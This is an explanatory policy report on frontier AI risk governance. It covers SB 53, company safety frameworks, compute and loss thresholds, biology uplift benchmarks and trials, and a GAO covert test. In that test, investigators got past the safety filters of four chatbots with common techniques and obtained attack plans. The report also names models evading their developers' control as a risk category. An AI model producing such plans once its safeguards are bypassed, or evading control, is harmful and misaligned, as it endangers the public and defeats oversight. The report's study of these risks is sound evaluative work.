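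The law is about "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to involve a model that does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
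- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

This definition leaves out much of the misuse that worries officials. If a gang uses a model to write malicious code but directs the attack itself, the attack may not count, because humans were supervising the model. The single-incident rule excludes even more. A wave of 20,000 extortion attacks costing $100,000 each would cause $2 billion in losses, but no single attack would come near the limit.

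The law also disregards dangerous information that people can find in a similar form elsewhere, which resembles the idea of uplift. The other source can't be a general-purpose AI model, so a developer can't excuse its model by pointing out that a competitor's gives the same answers.

The same figures may end up in federal law. Anthropic has proposed a federal bill that would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

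### What developers must publish

A large developer must publish a framework on its website. The framework explains how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it tests whether a model has reached them, which safeguards it then applies and how it checks that they work. It also covers the use of outside evaluators and the protection of model weights against theft. If the developer materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

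When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. According to CalMatters' digest of the bill, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using models inside the company. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety or national security.

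SB 53 leaves developers to set their own thresholds. A developer must follow its published framework and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation, but it could comply with a cyber threshold so high that no model would reach it for years. Violations may also be hard to detect. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

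In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on the year since the law passed, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the law's approach as a way to produce evidence. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own risk management, and government bodies then check their claims. The disclosures can inform stricter rules later. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

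Checking is less developed than disclosure. Singer and colleagues write that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also treat some basic questions as unsettled, including which companies should be covered and how detailed the frameworks should be. Three people involved in their report now work for organizations it concerns. One writer is at the Office of Emergency Services, another is at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group is at OpenAI.

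The most useful detail for an official comparing models would be each test's protocol, including the number of attempts and the cutoff.

### Three companies' thresholds for cyberattacks

The frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic differ widely in how they handle the same risk. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares these three and nine other policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The table summarises the cyber provisions in the 2025 versions METR used.

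| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "High": the model automates entire attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits flaws that matter in real operations | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | No formal threshold, but the company watches for models that greatly improve or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
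| Tests | Automated tests as indicators, with deeper expert study where needed | "Early warning" tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches the threshold | Specialised tests before or after release |
| Consequence | Safeguards before release, and during development too if the model reaches a higher "Critical" level | A safety case that the company's leadership must accept before general release | The company considers limiting access or releasing the model in stages |

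OpenAI's threshold describes what a model can do by itself. Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm would follow, so the company also has to estimate how many attackers would use the model and how much damage they would do.

Kimi K3 isn't subject to any of these policies, but its results show how they could lead to different decisions. In the joint British and American test, it completed an attack on a simulated company network in one of ten runs. The network had no defenders, so this isn't good evidence that the model could automate attacks on well-protected targets. Kimi K3 might therefore stay below OpenAI's threshold, but it could cross Google DeepMind's if thousands of criminals used it against small firms with poor security. Under Anthropic's policy, the company might have restricted access because of this result, but it wouldn't have been required to.

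Google DeepMind has since published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and Anthropic has also revised its policy. Revisions are sensible when models change this fast, but they make it harder to compare a company's assessments over time. A model rated "below the threshold" in 2026 may be far more dangerous than a predecessor given the same rating in 2025.

The companies are starting to use the same list of risks, though this doesn't give them a common cutoff. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice.

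### When a rival releases a dangerous model

Differences in measurement matter even more when one company's safeguards depend on another company's model. OpenAI's 2025 policy allows it to lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that lowering its requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

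Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar clause, which also applied if a rival was about to pass a threshold. If Anthropic lowered its safeguards under this clause, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Under a looser clause in Google DeepMind's policy from the same year, the company's adoption of some protections may depend on whether other developers adopt them too.

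The argument for these clauses is about marginal risk. If criminals can already get the same help from an unprotected model, strict safeguards on another model inconvenience its honest users without preventing many attacks. But the argument only works if the two models are comparable, and a small mistake in assessing the rival's model can make a large difference.

Suppose 1,000 criminals each attempt one attack. 20% succeed with the rival's unprotected model, and 25% would succeed with the developer's own model if its safeguards were lowered. Lowering them would then add 50 successful attacks. But if the true rate for the rival's model is only 10%, lowering them would add 150. The developer might believe the 20% figure because it tested the rival's model on easier tasks or relied on the rival's published score.

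The condition that a developer's safeguards remain stronger than its rival's has the same weakness. If two developers each test both models with attacks that their own engineers already know how to block, each could honestly conclude that the other's safeguards are weaker, and both could then lower their own. An outside evaluator could prevent this by attacking both models in the same way, as FAR.AI does for its security leaderboard.

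UK AISI estimates that open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, trail the frontier in cyber capability by only four to seven months. This makes the problem urgent, because a developer that read its clause broadly could find a reason to relax its cyber safeguards about half a year after each major release. It would be safer to require a test by a government institute, such as CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, before any developer invokes such a clause. The test would have to cover the specific kind of attack that the safeguards prevent.

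SB 53 wouldn't necessarily stop a developer from using a clause like this, because a developer that invokes a clause in its published framework is following that framework.

### Training compute as a stand-in for danger

SB 53 uses training compute to decide which models it covers, which avoids the disputes over capability tests. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, and doesn't have to agree with anyone about what makes a model dangerous. Even if compute is a poor measure of risk, it can be useful for deciding which models to test, provided the dangerous ones are among those selected.

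It may no longer do so. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote on X in early December that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and in many cases far fewer. He said this was true of some models that advanced the frontier.

According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figures include the later stages of training, so they are comparable with the count in SB 53. A reply to that post points out that, because the claim is only about "most" models, Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10²⁶. If they did, the law still covers the strongest models but misses some that are slightly weaker.

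A model below the threshold isn't a "frontier model" under SB 53, even if its developer is a large company that the law covers, so the developer doesn't have to publish a risk summary when it releases the model. Anthropic publishes safety reports anyway, but a less careful company could release an equally capable model without one.

California could lower its compute threshold to the EU's 10²⁵ operations, but that might not help for long. If the compute needed for a given capability fell to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2028 and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in 2029. A lower threshold would also cover more models that pose little risk. McCandlish's disclosure was well timed, because SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend whether to change the definition by 1 January 2027 and annually after that.

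Compute also doesn't separate one type of misuse from another. Two models trained with the same number of operations can differ greatly in what they know about viruses if one developer removed that material from the training data. Compute doesn't measure safeguards either. One remedy would be to keep the compute threshold and also cover any model that reaches a set score on a capability test.

### Measuring how well a model predicts text

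OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to publish another measure, pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published OpenAI's loss figures in November and suggested that labs adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by publishing Anthropic's figures, which include three unreleased models from August, September and November.

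A model reads text in pieces called tokens and assigns a probability p to each possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln p for the tokens that actually follow. Labs often convert it into perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a loss of ln 8 ≈ 2.08 and a perplexity of 8.

Loss has some advantages over benchmarks. It changes smoothly, doesn't depend on a judge, and is available before a developer turns the model into a product. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but warns that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

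A common limit would require labs to measure loss in the same way, which is harder than it sounds. Suppose two models process the same 1,000 characters of text:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 200 |
| Loss per token | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Perplexity | 7.4 | 11.0 |
| Total loss | 500 | 480 |
| Loss per character | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Model B predicts the text better than Model A, even though Model A has the lower perplexity. Model B's perplexity is higher only because it divides the text into fewer, longer tokens. For a fair comparison, labs would have to report loss per character on the same text, and all of them would have to keep that text out of their training data.

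The larger problem is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to write code and solve scientific problems by practising. A developer could make a model much better at hacking in this stage without changing it. Kaplan also plots the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score and does reflect later training. But that index measures general ability, and a model's knowledge of virology and its skill at hacking can improve at different rates, so the index has the same limitation for misuse as CAISI's overall score.

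In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic had previously suggested tracking three other things: how much AI research AI performs itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide up their compute. These measures are useful for judging how fast a company is moving, but a health department couldn't use them to determine whether a new model helps people make a weapon.

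### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposes five principles for legislation (Amodei, 2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. The speed limits would require a developer to wait before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one.

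Amodei suggests a legal wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Fourteen days is short compared with the time testing takes. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 after 22 days, and the EU's Code of Practice gives evaluators at least 20 business days for most risks. Sixty days would be enough for both, but perhaps not for a study of how well people perform in a laboratory with the model's help.

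Amodei mainly wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human control. The wait before a developer can use the model for AI research would reduce misuse only indirectly, by giving evaluators time to find dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. Unless another rule delayed the model's release, criminals could start using it while the developer was still waiting.

The rule also needs a definition of "much stronger". Suppose the law used a scale like CAISI's, on which 400 points multiply a model's odds of success by ten, and applied the wait to any model that gained 100 points. That gain would raise a 10% chance of solving a task to about 16%, which some people would call modest. If each score had a margin of error of 28 points, as in CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the margin for the difference would be about 40. A measured gain of 100 could be a true gain of 60 to 140, so a developer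 could dispute almost any decision near the threshold.

A developer could also avoid the wait by releasing several models that each gained 80 points. Measuring gains relative to the last model that went through a wait would close this loophole. Using pretraining loss as the trigger would create another, because a developer could improve the model through reinforcement learning instead.

Critics also object to letting Anthropic shape the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay in September, Karpf (2026) argued that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and was about to sell shares to the public. A slower pace could help the leader keep its lead. The November plan's call for legislation partly addresses this objection, but if the government relied on companies' own measurements, it would still depend on them to decide when the wait applies.

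### A hazard scale set by government

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal published in November without named authors, would take that decision away from companies. The first problem it lists is "No common measuring stick". Nuclear facilities are assigned hazard categories, each with required safeguards, while AI developers write their own categories and safeguards.

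Under the proposal, NIST and the Energy Department's national laboratories would work with defence, intelligence and health agencies to define AI hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months, along with the safeguards each level requires. Federal examiners based inside AI companies would check the safeguards while the companies build their models. Companies that knowingly hide serious risks in AI systems for high-risk military and intelligence work could face civil liability.

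The proposal cites two precedents for the scale, which work differently. One is the Energy Department's system, which classifies a nuclear facility largely by how much radioactive material it holds. Each substance has a threshold quantity, and the department adds up the facility's fractions of those thresholds. A building with 60% of the threshold for one substance and 50% for another has a total of 1.1, so it is over the limit. AI has no comparable unit, so nobody knows how to add 60% of a dangerous level of hacking skill to 50% of a dangerous level of biological knowledge, or whether the sum would mean anything.

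Biosafety levels are the closer match, because they rely on expert judgement. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health describe four levels in a shared manual. They range from level 1, which is little more than good laboratory practice and is used for harmless bacteria, to level 4, which requires sealed rooms and protective suits and is used for Ebola. Experts consider how easily a microbe infects people, how severe the disease is, whether a treatment exists and what the laboratory plans to do with the microbe. For example, a laboratory may handle a patient's blood sample containing HIV at level 2 but need level 3 to grow the virus in large quantities.

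That last feature would carry over well to AI. The same model could have one level as a chatbot with filters and a higher level when customers can retrain it. Anthropic has already borrowed the idea for its own numbered safety levels, so the new part of the proposal is that the government would define the levels for everyone.

The analogy is weaker for deliberate misuse, because biosafety levels mainly protect laboratory workers and their neighbours from accidents and assume that the people in the laboratory want to follow the rules. A better comparison for misuse is the separate US programme that controls who may possess the most dangerous microbes and toxins, which includes background checks. An AI misuse scale would likewise need rules about who gets access to a model, as well as how the company stores it.

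Containing an AI model also differs from containing Ebola samples in a laboratory, because an AI company makes money by giving customers access to its models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model may be able to remove the required safeguards, so the highest levels would have to either prohibit publishing the weights or accept that risk. The proposal doesn't specify which, and American rules couldn't prevent a foreign developer from publishing its own weights.

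Microbes are also easier to classify than AI models because they usually stay much the same for years, and doctors have records of the people they infected. A model can become more dangerous when somebody gives it better tools, so officials would have to reassess models often, and they have few incidents to learn from. Publishing the levels within six months would be fast for a government, but UK AISI's estimate of the lag suggests that open-weight models could by then match the closed models the agencies had based their work on.

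In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) raises the more basic objection that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no scale on which every step is the same size. This is a serious problem for claims that progress is speeding up. It matters less for hazard levels, because level 4 doesn't have to be twice as dangerous as level 2. The levels only need to be in the right order, with boundaries that evaluators can apply consistently.

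Even that requires more testing than most evaluators do now. Suppose a cyber level began at a 10% success rate on the simulated company network. Kimi K3's one success in ten runs is far too little evidence to tell whether its true rate is above or below 10%. Even ten successes in 100 runs would be compatible with a true rate anywhere in the range of roughly 5% to 18%. The agencies could put a model in the higher level unless its whole range lay below the boundary, which would give developers a reason to pay for more runs.

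A coalition that includes Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety's political arm wants such decisions to be binding. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the other signatories asked Congress to have the government, not companies, set enforceable standards and to require independent audits. They also asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. If Congress agreed, SB 53 would remain in force alongside a federal hazard scale, and Californians could compare the level examiners gave a model with its developer's published risk assessment.

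## Biology benchmarks and a laboratory trial with novices

A government scale for biological hazards would need evidence about how much a model helps people with laboratory work. Most of the evidence comes from written tests, and the best models overtook most expert virologists on these tests in 2025. In the largest laboratory trial so far, novices who used 2025 models completed the main tasks no more often than novices who had only the internet.

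### The written tests

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early test called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cyber security. The paper also used the questions to check whether "unlearning" had removed dangerous knowledge from a model. WMDP is now mainly of historical interest. A model can pick the right fact from four options without being able to work out why an experiment failed.

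The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, is closer to laboratory work. It has 322 questions written by virologists. A typical question describes a laboratory problem, often with an image, and lists several statements about it. The test-taker has to mark every correct statement and no incorrect ones. With five statements, a random guess has a 1 in 32 chance of being right.

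Virologists with internet access correctly answered an average of 22.1% of the questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, which put it at the 94th percentile of these experts. But o3 got more than half of the questions wrong, and a novice relying on it wouldn't know which answers were incorrect.

Scores have risen since then. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached 57.4%, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety report on the model. On another set of long-form virology tasks, the models Anthropic compared scored between 79% and 100%, so that test has little room left to distinguish between future models.

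Whether models beat experts depends on the test, so a single result can lead officials to overestimate the models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results from two troubleshooting tests. On 350 unpublished virology questions, every model scored above the human average of 40%. On 108 questions about errors in common laboratory protocols, every model scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with PhDs.

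### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone, so that keener students couldn't choose the AI group.

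The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, with the safety filters switched off. For the other group, firewalls blocked all known AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. The staff who graded the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

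The five tasks represented steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, but none involved a dangerous pathogen. The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | 95% confidence interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
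| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

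The best evidence of a benefit from AI is for growing cells. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it, which is a statistically significant difference. This result deserves some caution because Hong and colleagues tested four individual tasks as secondary outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴).

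Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these steps, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the internet group. The steps aren't independent, because someone who gives up early misses every later step in that task. A few extra early dropouts in the internet group could therefore put the AI group ahead on many steps at once. The result still suggests that AI helped people get started, and someone who gets started might succeed with more than eight weeks.

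The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models. The Forum also had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues had little opportunity to bias the main result, because they registered the main outcome in advance and finished the analysis plan before they knew who was in which group.

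### How large an effect could the trial have missed?

When a result isn't statistically significant, chance could explain the difference, but the true difference may not be zero. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so two more successes in the AI group would have raised its rate to 7.8%, above the internet group's 6.6%.

The confidence interval for the ratio is wide enough that AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from about 7% to 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only 36% of the time. It would have missed even a tripling of the odds about a quarter of the time.

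The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. In a companion survey, experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%.

The trial can rule out some large effects. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups' success rates runs from 9.9 percentage points in the internet group's favour to 6.9 points in the AI group's favour. The 15-point gain that the forecasters had expected is well outside this range. The forecasters had also expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, and the trial does not rule this out, because 2.25 is within the interval for the ratio of the two success rates.

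An official estimating risk needs the difference in success rates more than the ratio. If 1,000 novices tried the same tasks, the upper end of the interval would correspond to 69 additional successes. It would be a mistake to enter zero in the risk estimate just because the result wasn't statistically significant. A better estimate would use the whole interval, with 69 as a pessimistic case.

To get a more precise answer, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that accounts for differences in skill between participants. They estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. They designed this analysis after the trial, and it assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related. The result is reasonable evidence of a modest benefit, but a significant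 result on the outcome they had chosen in advance would have been stronger evidence.

### Why the benchmark scores didn't carry over

Experts write the questions in tests such as the VCT, and they know which details matter. A beginner may leave out the crucial detail or not realise that anything has gone wrong. Beginners also struggle to recognise bad answers. When participants in the trial asked for help assembling DNA, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the correct materials at a similar rate.

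Some skills are also hard to learn from text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

Participants may not have got the most out of the models. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment can be very informative. But people who used AI more didn't do significantly better at growing cells, so encouraging heavier use might not have changed much.

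Success was concentrated in a few people. Participants had to grow cells before they could attempt to produce a virus. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing a virus, about two people in each group would have completed all three core tasks, but four did in one group and five in the other. This suggests that ability or persistence carried over from one task to another. A model's effect on the most capable tenth of novices may therefore matter more for misuse than its effect on the average novice, but a trial of this size provides very little evidence about that tenth.

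The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the steps. AI might be more or less useful for some of these than it was for the laboratory tasks in the trial.

### Studies that found more uplift

Other studies have found much larger benefits, mostly on written work. The AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as they were with the internet alone. The users and the comparison group resemble those in the Boston trial, so the most likely reason for the different result is the task. A model can write most of a protocol for a user, but the user has to do laboratory work, such as keeping cells alive, by hand.

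Anthropic ran its own trial of written virology protocols for the Mythos Preview safety report. Average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 in the best group, according to *Section 2*. The difference from the Boston trial's results could reflect the task or the model, because Mythos Preview is much newer than the models used in Boston. Nobody has repeated the bench trial with a 2026 model, so it is impossible to separate the two explanations.

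Good plans still matter, because a group that already includes a skilled technician might lack only the plan. Such a group could gain far more from AI than the Boston novices did. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained researchers benefit more because they can ask precise questions and spot mistakes. Studies of written plans may therefore be a better guide to the risk from skilled groups, although bench trials may be better for judging the risk from lone beginners.

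Earlier laboratory studies do little to settle the matter. Hong and colleagues say these studies are rare, and that they were short or had ten or fewer participants.

### How Anthropic decides

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for existing weapons and CB-2 for new ones. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage, according to *CB Threat Models*, another online summary of the Mythos Preview report. A model reaches CB-2 if it can functionally replace the experts whose shortage limits the development of new weapons, according to Anthropic's September 2026 report on Mythos 5.1.

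The participants in the Boston trial closely match the people in the definition of CB-1, but Anthropic didn't wait for a trial like it before putting Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in 2025. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) lists the tests behind that decision, which included trials on acquiring bioweapons, red-teaming by experts and written virology questions. Opus 4 was later one of the models in the Boston trial. The trial found no clear benefit, but it couldn't rule out a doubling of novices' success, so it doesn't show that the precaution was unnecessary.

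By 2026, Anthropic was routinely treating its strongest models as having reached CB-1, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September. It did so for Mythos Preview partly because the model could give specific, actionable information that saved even experts substantial time. The resulting safeguards included real-time filters, controls on who can get exemptions from them, and better protection of the model's weights. Wrongly deciding that a model is below the threshold could do far more harm than wrongly treating it as having reached CB-1, which deprives legitimate biologists of some help.

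The decisions about CB-2 have been closer. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 hadn't reached the threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 hadn't reached CB-2, and in November it decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't either.

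*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, quotes the main results of an exercise behind the November decision. Teams used the model to write research reports for a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths.

| Measure | Result with Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|
| Graders' estimate of the time needed to reproduce the reports without the model | 15 working days (8.4 for Opus 5.5) |
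| Participants who said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it | 13 of 16 (bacteriophages), 14 of 16 (rare earths) |
| Highest feasibility score for any report so far | 3 out of 10 |
| Main weaknesses | Overestimated how new its ideas were, cited literature of little relevance |

If 16 hours is two working days, the graders' estimate implies that the model made the teams about 7.5 times as fast. This is much weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, because the graders had to imagine how the work would have gone without the model, and participants who have just finished a task with AI may underestimate what they could have done alone. The low feasibility scores also suggest that the model helped less than the speed estimate implies, since a team that quickly produces an unworkable plan hasn't replaced a rare expert.

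Anthropic also uses automated tests for CB-2. In one, models predict what a biological sequence does. According to *Section 2*, Mythos Preview's average result was above the 75th percentile of leading American specialists in machine learning for biology, but the model didn't consistently match the 90th. A test like this is easy to repeat for every new model, but it covers only a small part of the expertise needed for a weapon.

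### Would the tests catch a sudden change?

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 hasn't crossed the higher threshold, but wants Anthropic to say what results would have led to the opposite decision. Mowshowitz also expects that somebody will eventually find a way around the models' current weaknesses and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

The exercise gives some support to this doubt. Teams reported significant operational problems that came from particular products and tools, not necessarily from the model's abilities. If Anthropic fixed those problems, or an outside team built better tools, the same model might become much more useful without a new release to trigger a test. A model that is poor at judging which ideas are new could also be dangerous when used by someone who is good at it. Anthropic could reduce this risk by repeating the exercise whenever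 the tools improve substantially, and by stating in advance which feasibility score would count as a warning.

The threshold can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the company's policy changes, so the June and November decisions may not have used the same definition. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to modify a threshold or find a way to ignore it if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, but to act as if a model had crossed a threshold if the model is obviously dangerous.

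In practice, Anthropic's protections don't depend entirely on CB-2. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* says the company introduced protections for Mythos 5 in response to both thresholds, although it judged that the model had reached only the lower one. The post proposes intermediate warning levels based on which bottlenecks a model removes. For example, a model that removes the difficulty of finding the right materials could trigger new protections even if it still can't plan a whole project.

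Anthropic also released the November model in two versions. Fable 5.2 has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). An official who reads that a model is below CB-2 should therefore ask which version the statement covers and who can use it.

### Slow trials and fast models

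Bench trials are the closest thing to direct evidence about novices, but they take too long to guide a release decision. The Boston trial held its first session in June 2025 and was published in February 2026, almost eight months later. Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about five months. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their results to estimate the worst case for frontier models.

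Trials are also expensive. Hong and colleagues paid their 153 participants by the hour and scheduled nearly 24,000 hours of laboratory time in total. A trial with enough power to detect a modest effect on a difficult task would cost far more. The table uses the same one-sided test and 90% chance of detection that Hong and colleagues planned for.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed in each group |
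|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 9.9% | About 1,190 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | About 350 |
| 30% | 45% | About 175 |

A trial needs about seven times as many participants to detect a 50% relative improvement in the success rate when 6.6% of people succeed without AI as when 30% do. Researchers could therefore recruit far fewer participants by choosing moderately difficult tasks or by using progress through the steps as the main outcome. But success at an easier task is weaker evidence that someone could make a weapon.

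A government could keep a laboratory ready and run the same tasks every year with the latest models. This would avoid the delay of designing a new trial each time and let officials see whether uplift was growing. To save money, the government could reuse earlier results from the internet-only group, although recruits from different years might differ in skill and the internet will contain more AI-written advice.

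Repeated trials would also show how far to trust the faster written tests, if the models in each trial took those tests too. There is only one large trial to compare with the scores, so nobody can yet say how much more a novice would achieve in the laboratory with a model that scores 57% on the VCT than with one that scores 44%.

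## The US Government Accountability Office's covert test of four chatbots

The novices in the Boston trial used models with the safety filters switched off. People using a chatbot at home face those filters, and the company can suspend their accounts. In spring 2026, staff of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, tested whether these protections would stop a user from planning an attack. They posed as ordinary users of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, without telling the developers, and got feasible plans from all four.

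Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, asked GAO how people could misuse commercial AI to threaten national security and the economy. GAO sent her its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on 16 October and released it to the public on 18 November. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) quotes an interview in which Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, explained that the study was unusual for an agency that mostly reviews government programmes.

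### How GAO ran the test

GAO picked the four most popular platforms as of April 2026, based on usage statistics. After talking to experts, it chose two scenarios, an attack meant to cause mass casualties and an attack meant to cause economic damage. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and tested each platform once. GAO labeled the platforms A to D in its published results, so readers can't tell which company's product gave which plan.

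Every platform's safeguards at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended the account. Each time, GAO's staff bypassed them with commonly known techniques. Within 12 hours, each platform had suggested a target and a method, and three of the four had also suggested when to attack. GAO notes that the time needed to get these answers could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

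GAO then checked whether the plans would work. It agreed with experts on which parts it could safely validate, and checked those through research, surveillance and interviews. According to Walsh, the experts confirmed that the attacks would have had an effect. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, also reports that investigators who visited the sites found that one plan had roads in the wrong place and another overlooked an obstacle.

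GAO asked specialists whether the advice was right, which is a better check than most benchmarks have. An answer can get full credit under the FORTRESS rubrics, for example, even if its content is false. But the specialists could validate only some parts of each plan, and nobody tested whether an untrained person could have carried it out.

### What a benchmark would have missed

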